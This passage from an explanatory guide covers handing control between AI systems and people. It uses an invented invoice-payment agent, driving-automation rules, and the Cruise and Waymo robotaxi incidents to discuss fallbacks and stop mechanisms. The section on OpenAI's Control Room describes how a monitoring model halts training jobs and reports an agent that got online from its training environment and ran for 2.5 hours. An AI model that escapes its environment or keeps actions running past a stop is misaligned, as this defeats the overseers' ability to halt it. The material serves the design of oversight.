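4. Engagement: the clerk takes over the control points for approving and rejecting these payments.
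5. Disengagement: the module releases the same control points and can no longer approve the payments.

ISO/IEC define a transfer by the last two steps and add that engagement can include a confirmation. They also note that a transfer hands over control points without applying any control. After step 5, the forty payments are therefore in the same state as before, and if the agent sends payments unless somebody objects, they will still go out. A clerk who thinks that taking over has paused the agent might phone the supplier first and then find the money gone. The designers could have the alert pause these payments automatically, but this is a separate control, and someone has to decide which controller applies it.

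The definitions do not specify whether engagement or disengagement comes first, and either order can cause problems. If the module disengages while the clerk is at lunch, nobody holds the control points. Payments that need approval then pile up, and the rest go out unmonitored. If the clerk engages first, both hold the control points until the module disengages, and the module may approve a payment that the clerk is still checking.

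One solution is to treat the handover as a transaction. ISO/IEC define this database term as a set of related operations with four properties: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. In a handover, atomicity would mean that the release and the takeover either both happen or both fail. Isolation would keep other parts of the system from acting on a half-finished handover, and durability would preserve the record of who is in charge if the software crashed. Until the clerk confirms, the module would remain in control and could hold the forty payments but not approve them.

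A description of a handover is also clearer when it states what the new controller controls. If the clerk takes over approving payments while the agent goes on preparing them, the clerk controls the agent. If the clerk switches the agent off and types the payments by hand, the clerk controls the payment process and the agent no longer takes part. Car makers usually mean the second kind of handover when they speak of a driver taking back control, because the automation stops steering and the driver starts.

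### Uncertainty on both sides

ISO/IEC warn that both the AI system and the external agent can be uncertain during a transfer of control, and advise designers to remove, minimise or mitigate this uncertainty. The module cannot detect whether the clerk has understood the alert or just dismissed it. The clerk may not know how many of the forty payments have already gone out, or whether the module is still approving others for the same supplier.

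These problems need separate remedies. The module needs evidence about the clerk, and a click on "accept" is weak evidence because it shows only that someone was at the desk. Asking the clerk to pick the supplier's correct account from the company's records would provide slightly stronger evidence. The clerk needs a short summary of the current state, for example that the agent has sent 12 payments, is holding 28 and has stopped preparing new ones for this supplier.

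Since uncertain states count as unsafe, the agent should also hold the payments whenever the outcome of a transfer of control is unclear. Software that pays invoices can pause easily, but a car at motorway speed keeps moving while it is unclear whether the computer or the driver is in control.

### What a transfer costs

According to ISO/IEC, a transfer ideally stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and interrupts both sides as little as possible. For the invoice agent, time and interruption matter most, because the clerk has to stop other work and read up on the case. For a car, space matters too, since the road ahead has to be clear for as long as the handover takes. Energy might matter for a warehouse robot that has to hold up a heavy load until an operator arrives. Complexity grows with the number of control points transferred.

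Suppose the module transfers 15 cases to the clerk over the day, and the clerk needs six minutes to read up on each. This takes 90 minutes, or €60 at the hourly rate of €40 used earlier. If the module collects the cases and hands them over in three 15-minute sessions, the cost falls to €30, but some suppliers wait several hours longer for their money. The saving is probably worth the delay for routine queries but not for a suspected fraud.

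Burdensome handovers can also make a system less safe, because the company will be tempted to raise the alert threshold until the module hardly ever alerts the clerk.

### The time budget

A transfer meant to prevent harm has to finish before the harm occurs, and the new controller still needs time to act afterwards. The condition is

T(harm) > t(detection) + t(alert) + t(orientation) + t(decision) + t(action)

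T(harm) is the time from the start of the problem to the damage. The detection phase lasts until the system registers the problem, and the alert phase lasts until the person notices the message. During orientation, the person works out what is going on. The decision and action phases follow, and the action phase includes the time before an instruction takes effect.

Suppose the bank executes the agent's payments two hours after receiving them and allows cancellation until then. The module checks for unusual patterns every 15 minutes. The clerk may take 20 minutes to see the alert, 25 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to cancel. That makes 75 minutes, which leaves 45 to spare. If the bank executed payments after one hour, the clerk would be too late, even with the same stop button.

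These figures should reflect slow cases rather than averages, because a time budget based on the average clerk will often fail. Orientation is the easiest phase to forget, since a test of the stop button measures only the action. If the total time is too long, designers can speed up the phases or delay the harm, for example by asking the bank for a longer cancellation period. They can also let the old controller continue safely until the new one is ready, as lawmakers have done for cars.

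### Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the timing of a transfer of control in seconds. It covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods within a motorway lane, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

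The system begins a transfer with a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects them. It also makes the demand at once if a failure keeps it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

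At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second. The last row of this table assumes steady braking at 4 m/s², the strongest deceleration the system should normally aim for.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears with a sound or vibration, and on-board displays stop showing films and other non-driving content | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m |
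| 10 s at the earliest | The car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car stands still | 524 m |

The ten seconds are the minimum time the system waits for the driver, not the time left before a crash. The system must keep driving while it waits, including emergency braking if another car cuts in. For a planned event, it must make its demand early enough to wait the ten seconds and still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, with the braking given in the table, that means at least 524 metres before the exit.

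After a severe failure, such as the loss of power or a vital control unit, the system may start the automatic stop immediately and may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. It must still aim for a safe transfer to the driver, but the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds.

#### Who holds the wheel

United Nations rules generally require the driver to engage before the system disengages. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. Drivers can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration, which varies with the driver's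 attentiveness, so that a knee against the wheel does not switch the system off.

A driver who takes over by braking also applies a control in the same movement. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the handover does not itself apply any control, but combining the two makes sense in a car because it saves time. The clerk's "reject" button could work the same way, stopping the payment and making the clerk its controller.

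Under Regulation No. 157, the driver's input normally has priority over the system's while both are active. However, the system may weaken or suppress an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. Overriding the driver is defensible when a startled driver steers sharply towards a lorry, but it makes the driver's safety depend on the system judging the danger correctly.

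Once the lane-keeping system is off, the car may not switch automatically to a lesser function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise drivers might think they have full control when they have only partial control, or the reverse. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on.

Handing control back to the machine is slower and involves more checks than taking it from the machine. The driver has to switch the system on deliberately. It must not activate unless the driver is seated, belted and available, the road and weather are suitable, the system's self-check has succeeded and the data recorder is working. After an automatic stop, the driver must also restart the engine before using the system again.

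#### Whether the driver is available

The system must also check whether the driver could respond to a transition demand before one is needed. Under the United Nations rules, it must monitor several signs, such as blinking, closed eyes, deliberate head movements or use of the driving controls. At least two of these signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the system gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must make a transition demand.

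A driver who falls asleep just after passing both checks could count as available for another 30 seconds. The warning could then last 15 seconds and the transition demand at least 10, so it could take 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost two kilometres in 55 seconds. This delay is acceptable only because the system is still driving. A driver who had to catch the system's errors would need to be ready all the time.

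### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually study take-overs in driving simulators. The automation drives while the participants watch the road or do something else. When an alert sounds, the researchers time the first steering or braking. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 such studies. Take-over times averaged about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. People responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the alert included sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a phone or another device. Times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a designer who looks only at averages will underestimate how long the slowest drivers need.

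In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in a simulator, with and without something to read, and took back control when the system prompted them. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car that followed the timetable above would already have stopped before a driver who took 25 seconds regained control. But these drivers were under no pressure to hurry, so the longest times show how long people take when they feel they have time, which may be much longer than they need.

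A test that measures only how quickly drivers take back control can be misleading, because faster responses can be worse. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation less well.

Drivers take much longer to regain steady control than to put their hands on the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds. Unsteady steering does not mean that a driver is about to crash, and the drivers were in a simulator, where they knew they were in no danger. Still, ten seconds seems enough for most people to get their hands on the wheel but too little for many to drive as well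 as if they had been driving all along.

The attentiveness check in Regulation No. 157 detects a driver who takes the wheel while looking at a phone, but it cannot show that the driver has understood the traffic. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argues that eye-tracking cannot reveal whether a driver who looks at the road is thinking about something else. The objection is to separate rules for assistance systems, whose drivers remain legally responsible throughout. It is stronger for those systems because the driver may have to correct the car within a split second, but it also applies to lane keeping when the system returns control to the driver.

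Opening the alert is the clerk's equivalent of a driver touching the wheel. The company could measure readiness by giving clerks invented cases and timing how long they take to identify the wrong payments, including those not listed in the alert.

### The newer UN rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules that a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation, which the American road safety agency NHTSA explains each country has to build into its own law (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The other is a UN regulation for type approval, provisionally numbered 185. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will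 count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Regulation No. 157 remains in force, but its text is still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, a working party sent another supplement to the regulation for a vote in June 2026.

The new rules distinguish between automated driving features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, and features that do not. The vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that a system of the first kind must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. Much of the debate has been about what counts as evidence of readiness. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group accepted a proposal to specify where the user should have looked. Depending on the situation, the user may need to have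 looked at one or several zones, which include the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. This could make the check more demanding than one that requires a glance at the road, though it still measures only where the user looks.

The new rules also depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe) and monitoring in use than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits systems that differ widely in what their users must do. But a ten-second rule is easier to check than a manufacturer's argument that its users have enough time, which depends on the quality of the trials supporting it.

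Draft guidance from spring 2026 set loose expectations for those trials. One European Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of how much testing of the fallback response is enough. Another asked manufacturers to test people who resemble the expected users, not just engineers, and encouraged them to explain why they chose a given number of participants. The drafting group has listed transitions from automated driving to driver assistance as future work. These transitions are hard to make clear to the driver because the car keeps steering while responsibility passes to the driver.

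### When there is no driver

Car makers had a measure of controllability long before TS 8200. ISO 26262, the main standard on functional safety in road vehicles, defines it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions. TS 8200 asks whether a controller can intervene at all, while ISO 26262 asks how likely a driver is to succeed in time. It sorts hazards into four classes:

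| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

Engineers set a safety integrity level from A to D based on the controllability class, the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises. Level D requires the most rigorous development. If a fault could kill someone in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to C and C3 to D. Manufacturers therefore have less work to do if they can show that drivers could avoid the harm.

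A trial in which every participant avoids the harm needs 29 participants to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would avoid it, and 299 to show that at least 99% would. The participants also have to be in the same state as drivers would be when the fault occurs. A driver who is watching the road may easily correct a small steering error that someone reading a magazine would not notice. With automated lane keeping, the same fault could therefore belong in C1 before the driver switches the system on and in C3 once the driver has stopped watching the road.

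Without a driver, the controllability classes no longer distinguish between hazards. Putting every hazard in C3 because nobody on board can react would be cautious, but it would give a vehicle with two independent braking systems the same class as one with no backup. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two further measures, transferability and predictability. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, and they offer the measures as a supplement for standards bodies to consider.

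Transferability is a vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving function to a fallback mechanism and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. The transfer must not create a new hazard. The classes range from T0, a seamless transfer to a fully redundant system, to T3, where the vehicle has no usable fallback. For each claim, Shinde and colleagues want engineers to record the conditions, the type of fault, where the vehicle stopped, and how long it took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the safe state. The time budget is the same as in a handover to a person, except that a machine takes over, so orientation and decision take only computing time.

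The class depends on the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate, so that a few good results don't count for too much. Twenty successful stops in twenty attempts are a success rate of 100%, but with 95% confidence they show only that the true rate is above about 86%. Shinde and colleagues have not yet fixed numerical thresholds for the classes, because these are left to be set for each type of vehicle and operating area. Until then, two companies could assign different classes to the same result.

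The most useful idea from Shinde and colleagues is to compare the fallback that designers planned with the one a vehicle can achieve in a given place. For example, a lorry with a reliable backup that can take it to the hard shoulder is rated T1 by design. Where roadworks have closed the shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, and the evidence supports T2 at most. If the two ratings differ by one class, Shinde and colleagues propose that the company qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry off such roads. If they differ by two or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the company changes the design or the operating area.

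Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they have to commit to their own. Shinde and colleagues describe it with two probability distributions, one over the movements an observer would expect next and one over the goals the observer would infer from the vehicle's behaviour so far. A cyclist and a lorry driver may expect different things, so each type of observer gets its own model. The vehicle need not imitate an average human driver, but it will score badly if it brakes for no visible reason, even when it breaks no traffic rule.

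Transferability fits the ISO/IEC notion of control well, since a separate fallback mechanism can be a controller and take over control points. Predictability fits less well, because a cyclist who can tell where a lorry is going and swerves to avoid it has no authority over the lorry and no control point to use. Predictability is worth measuring, but it should not make up for a poor fallback in the overall rating, because the vehicle's owner would then be relying on other road users to avoid harm.

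In offices too, a planned transfer of control may not be achievable. The invoice agent's design may name the clerk as the person who takes over at any time, but nobody can take over if the agent also pays invoices at three in the morning, when the clerk is asleep.

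## Choosing a fallback state and a way to stop

If an alert at three in the morning reaches nobody, the invoice agent still has to do something until the clerk arrives. It could stop all payments, pay only small invoices or hand the work to a backup program. Its designers have to choose this fallback state in advance. The system enters it when normal operation or a transfer of control fails. Designers intend the fallback state to be safe, but whether it is safe depends on the circumstances at the time.

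### When the system cannot take instructions

A fallback matters most when nobody can get an instruction through to the system. ISO/IEC define an out-of-control state as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute "feasible control instructions". An invoice agent that fails to recall money the bank paid out last week is not out of control, because no feasible instruction could have recalled it. The definition also excludes a system that could obey a stop command but resists it, which is a separate problem.

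ISO/IEC name four causes of this state and leave the list open:

| Cause | Invented example | Safeguard that does not rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communication | The office network fails, so the pause command never arrives | The control module blocks payments after a minute without contact with the clerk's console |
| Defect | A bug traps the agent in a loop in which it never checks for commands | The bank refuses orders above a daily total |
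| Limited resources | The server is so busy that the command waits behind 500 invoices | A separate processor handles commands |
| Security | An intruder locks the clerk out | The security officer revokes the agent's credentials at the bank |

A fallback that starts with a command to the agent would not work in any of the four cases. Either a missing signal has to trigger it, through what engineers call a watchdog timer, or someone has to take away something the agent needs, such as its credentials. The timer's waiting time is a compromise. If the agent sends five payments a second, a one-minute timer lets 300 more through, but a one-second timer would stop all payments at every brief network fault.

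The definitions make more sense if loss of control matters only while there is something left to control. Taken literally, they imply that a switched-off computer is not in a safe state, because it cannot receive instructions and its state therefore involves a loss of control, even though it can no longer do anything. With the invoice agent, there is often something left to control, because orders may be waiting at the bank that the clerk could still cancel. The designers should therefore make it possible to switch off the language model while the control module keeps running.

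### Halt, degrade, continue or hand over

Designers have four basic options for a fallback:

| Fallback | What the invoice agent does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Sends nothing until the clerk returns | It is simple and easy to test | Urgent payments wait too |
| Degrade | Pays only small invoices from known suppliers | Most of the useful work continues | The fault may affect this work as well |
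| Continue to a safe place | Completes the current payment, then stops | Nothing is left half done | A faulty system has to work a little longer |
| Pass to a second system | Leaves fixed monthly bills to a simpler program | The service continues | One cause may disable both systems |

Halting is best when doing nothing is harmless, as it usually is when payments are paused overnight. An aircraft in flight cannot halt. Degrading suits a fault whose extent the designers understand. For example, an agent that can no longer check new bank details can still pay accounts that have not changed. If nobody knows what is wrong, the rule that uncertain states count as unsafe favours halting.

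A second system helps only as far as it fails independently of the first. Suppose the main system fails on one day in 1,000 and the backup fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on one day in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of the main system's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a power cut in the server room. The probability of a double failure on a given day becomes

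0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006

or about one day in 17,000, which is six times as often. Even a backup that never failed by itself would improve this only to one day in 20,000. The company would gain more by giving the two systems separate power supplies.

A fallback state may also be safe only for a while. Suppliers will hardly notice if the agent holds their payments overnight, but after two weeks some of them may stop delivering. Designers should specify how long a fallback state remains acceptable and what happens after that. For example, the invoice agent might phone the clerk's deputy after four hours.

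### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the IEC standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The standard does not cover payment software, so the third column of this table is only an analogy.

| Category | How the machine stops | Equivalent for the invoice agent | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts power to the moving parts at once | Revoke the bank credentials immediately | Yes |
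| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | Settle the current payment, then revoke the credentials | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | Pause and keep the credentials | No |

Category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency because it leaves the machine powered, so a fault or a stray signal can start it again. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, but a heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after it loses power. Braking the blade before cutting the power, as in category 1, can be safer. The controls have to work during the braking, so it is sensible to add a time limit after which the power goes off regardless.

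By this analogy, the clerk's pause command is not an emergency stop. It is good enough for everyday queries, but an intruder who controls the agent could resume the payments. The company also needs a stop that takes away the agent's ability to pay. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but leaves the type of stop to the designers.

The IEC also requires a separate start command to restart a machine after its emergency stop is reset. Likewise, after the bank restores the invoice agent's credentials, the agent should stay suspended until an authorised person restarts it.

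### The minimal risk condition

The usual fallback state in driving automation is the "minimal risk condition", a term from J3016, a classification by the engineering society SAE International. It means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car with a driver may enter it if the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, while a robotaxi has to reach it without a driver's help.

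Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out, and SAE excludes safety from the scope of J3016. A car can meet the definition by stopping in its lane or by driving to the kerb first. Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged car but may block traffic or lead to a rear-end collision. Driving to the kerb clears the road, but the car must detect what is around and underneath it.

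#### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. It had no passengers or safety driver on board. Koopman reconstructed the events from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto a crossing against the signal while the robotaxi and a Nissan drive towards it |
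| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it; immediate braking would still have avoided contact |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.2 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
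| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about six metres |

Without the wheel slip, which the pedestrian's legs caused, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

The software chose the wrong fallback because it had misread the collision. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that its cars pulled over after some collisions and stayed put after others, depending on who was involved and on the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software could choose wrongly when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. The pullover was unnecessary as well as dangerous, because the car was already in the outermost lane. According to Cruise, a map error contributed to the wrong choice by keeping the software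 from recognising this.

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that it should at least have had to get the remote assistants' permission before moving again. They connected within five seconds, so even a short wait would have given them a chance to keep it still. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

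Under the ISO/IEC rule on uncertain states, the stopped car's state counts as unsafe because the software had lost track of a person nearby, but the rule does not specify whether the car should stay or move. Comparing the possible errors is more useful. Waiting unnecessarily blocks a lane for a few minutes, while moving unnecessarily may crush somebody. After any collision that might involve a person, the car should therefore wait until someone has checked.

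Koopman speculates that Cruise may have designed its cars to move quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. His timeline relies on the two reports, one heavily redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they portray Cruise as favourably as possible.

Stopping the car did not get the pedestrian any help either. A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. A fallback plan for an automated car should include calling the emergency services after a crash.

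California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country two days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and recalled all 950 cars in November. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that new software would make the cars stay where they were in similar cases. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

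#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. The traffic lights there went dark and mobile networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally, a car also requests confirmation of its choice from a remote worker. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

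Others stopped, some before an intersection with their hazard lights flashing and some in the middle of one, so that drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) reported that so many cars had stopped that the remote assistance system no longer worked as intended.

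A system that works well on ordinary days can still fail this way. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. Cars rarely wait when five requests arrive each minute, but if 300 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. The cars all relied on the same fallback, and the power cut made them need it at once. A company with 50 invoice agents would have the same problem if a bank outage sent all their cases to one clerk.

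Waymo halted the service that evening and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On 23 December, the company promised better emergency procedures, more work with first responders and a software update that would make its cars cross such intersections more decisively. The update should also help the cars recognise a large power cut and pull over safely without overwhelming the remote workers, according to SiliconANGLE. Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025) adds that a Californian regulator was looking into the stalled cars.

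The two companies corrected opposite errors, and each correction would be dangerous in the other situation. A car that stays where it is after every problem will block a dark intersection, while one that moves off after a collision may drag somebody. A robotaxi therefore needs two fallback states, one for possible collisions, in which it stays still until someone has checked, and one for other faults, in which it first clears the intersection. To choose between them, the car must detect collisions reliably. Cruise's car detected the impact but misjudged what kind it was.

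Waymo's solution shortens queues by having cars send fewer requests, but the cars will also make more decisions without a human check, in unusual conditions when such a check may be most valuable. Waymo could reduce this risk by letting cars ask for help after they have cleared the intersection.

### Stopping halfway through a payment

The invoice agent cannot block an intersection, but it can stop at a bad moment. Each payment has four steps:

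1. The agent records in the company's ledger that it intends to pay.
2. It sends the order to the bank.
3. The bank moves the money.
4. The agent records the bank's confirmation.

Ideally, the whole payment would be an atomic, all-or-nothing operation. The company can arrange this within its own database, where the software can cancel unfinished entries after a crash. But the bank's records are outside that database, and cancelling a ledger entry does not bring back money that has left the account.

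| The agent stops after | The real situation | What to do before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The bank has no order | Send the order or cancel the entry |
| Step 2 | The bank has the order but has not carried it out | Cancel the order or let it proceed |
| Step 3 | The supplier has the money | Record the payment and do not send it again |
| Step 4 | The payment is complete | Nothing |

The ledger shows the same unfinished entry after each of the first three steps, so the agent has to check with the bank to find out whether it has paid. It should therefore record the intended payment before it sends anything and give each order a unique reference. The bank can then look up the order and reject a second one with the same reference, even if someone restarts the agent too early.

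An agent that is making payments can ordinarily spend a few seconds waiting for the bank's confirmation before it stops, as in a category 1 stop. If an intruder may be in control of the agent, it is better to revoke its credentials at once and sort out the unfinished payments afterwards.

Stopping an agent does not undo the payments it has completed. A transaction is durable, so its result survives a stop command just as it survives a crash. Suppose a clerk stops an agent partway through ten payments, when six are complete, one is on its way to the bank and three are waiting. The six remain paid, even if they all went to a thief. The stop prevents the last three, but the clerk has to find out what happened to the seventh.

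Getting that money back requires new operations. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise such operations, called a saga. A saga splits a long task into small transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and gives each a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If the task stops after Tⱼ, the system runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁. Compensation does not fully restore the earlier state. A refund corrects the balance, for example, but the supplier has still seen the payment and its reversal. Compensation may also be impossible, since the company cannot make a thief return the money. Designers should therefore identify the steps that they cannot compensate and require approval before them, because stopping the system afterwards will not undo them.

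### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Stopping a model job in a large computing centre also takes time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system of the same name that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI gave the same limit later that month in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If the monitoring model finds a possible problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.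 A cache, which temporarily stores earlier permission checks, delays the stop. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with its most advanced models. The company uses other means to shut down its public services. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is restored. This makes sense for research, where a false alarm mostly wastes computing time. But a robotaxi that stopped where it was whenever it lost contact with its control centre would cause the same problems as in the San Francisco power cut.

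How much an agent can do in 35 seconds depends on its speed. At a steady r actions per second, it completes r × t actions in t seconds. The rates in this table are invented. The last column uses two and a half hours, which is how long an OpenAI agent ran after it had reached the internet from its training environment, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

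| Rate | Actions in 35 seconds | Actions in 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one action every five seconds | 7 | 1,800 |
| One agent, five actions a second | 175 | 45,000 |
| 100 agents, each with one action every five seconds | 700 | 180,000 |

If the invoice agent sent five payments a second at the average value of €1,380 from the earlier example, about €240,000 would leave the account in 35 seconds. Although 35 seconds is much shorter than two and a half hours, the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's limit starts at the decision to intervene and excludes detection. If detection takes ten minutes, reducing the halt from 35 seconds to zero shortens the whole response by only about 6%.

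Stopping the output may not stop everything the model has set in motion. If an agent has written a program that sends payments and started it on another computer, the program can keep running without further output from the model. A limit at the bank would apply to both the agent and the program. If the bank accepted only one payment every three seconds, no more than 12 could go out in 35 seconds.

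## Deciding who oversees the system, when and how

A two-hour recall period protects the company only if somebody reads the alert in time. In the invoice agent's design, a clerk does this job. Whether one clerk is enough depends on how many alerts arrive, how long each takes to check and how much other work the clerk has.

### From technical means to people

TS 8200 covers states, control points and transfers of control, but does not specify whether the controller is a person. ISO/IEC 42105, which is still a draft from SC 42, covers oversight by people. Its published scope says the guidance applies to all types of organisation and to a system's whole life cycle, so a company would start work on oversight long before the agent exists. It might decide at the outset that the invoice agent will never pay salaries, and have the clerk practise on old invoices during testing. When it retires the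 agent, it would revoke the bank credentials so that a forgotten copy could not make payments.

ISO/IEC's 39-page draft is for sale but not public, and confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The scope does not specify which roles, shifts or skills the draft recommends.

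The ISO document 42105 offers guidance, which in ISO usage means recommendations rather than requirements. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, contains both requirements and guidance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists 42105 and the European series among the texts meant to guide compliance tests. Testers need requirements that a company can fail to meet, so the European draft should be more useful to them.

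### In, on and out of the loop

Most descriptions of oversight use three older terms. A human "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, a human "on the loop" watches and can step in, and with the human "out of the loop" the system acts alone. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons into these three groups in 2012.

Other sources define "on the loop" differently. In AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a person on the loop monitors the system in real time. The human oversight guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses the term for a person who checks actions afterwards and can reverse them. A clerk who reviews yesterday's payments and can reverse them is on the loop by AESIA's definition but not by AI Forum New Zealand's.

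The phrase "in the loop" has three separate histories, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people's interactions with a system can help train it further. If a clerk's corrections to a payment system only improve next month's version, the clerk is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but cannot stop a payment.

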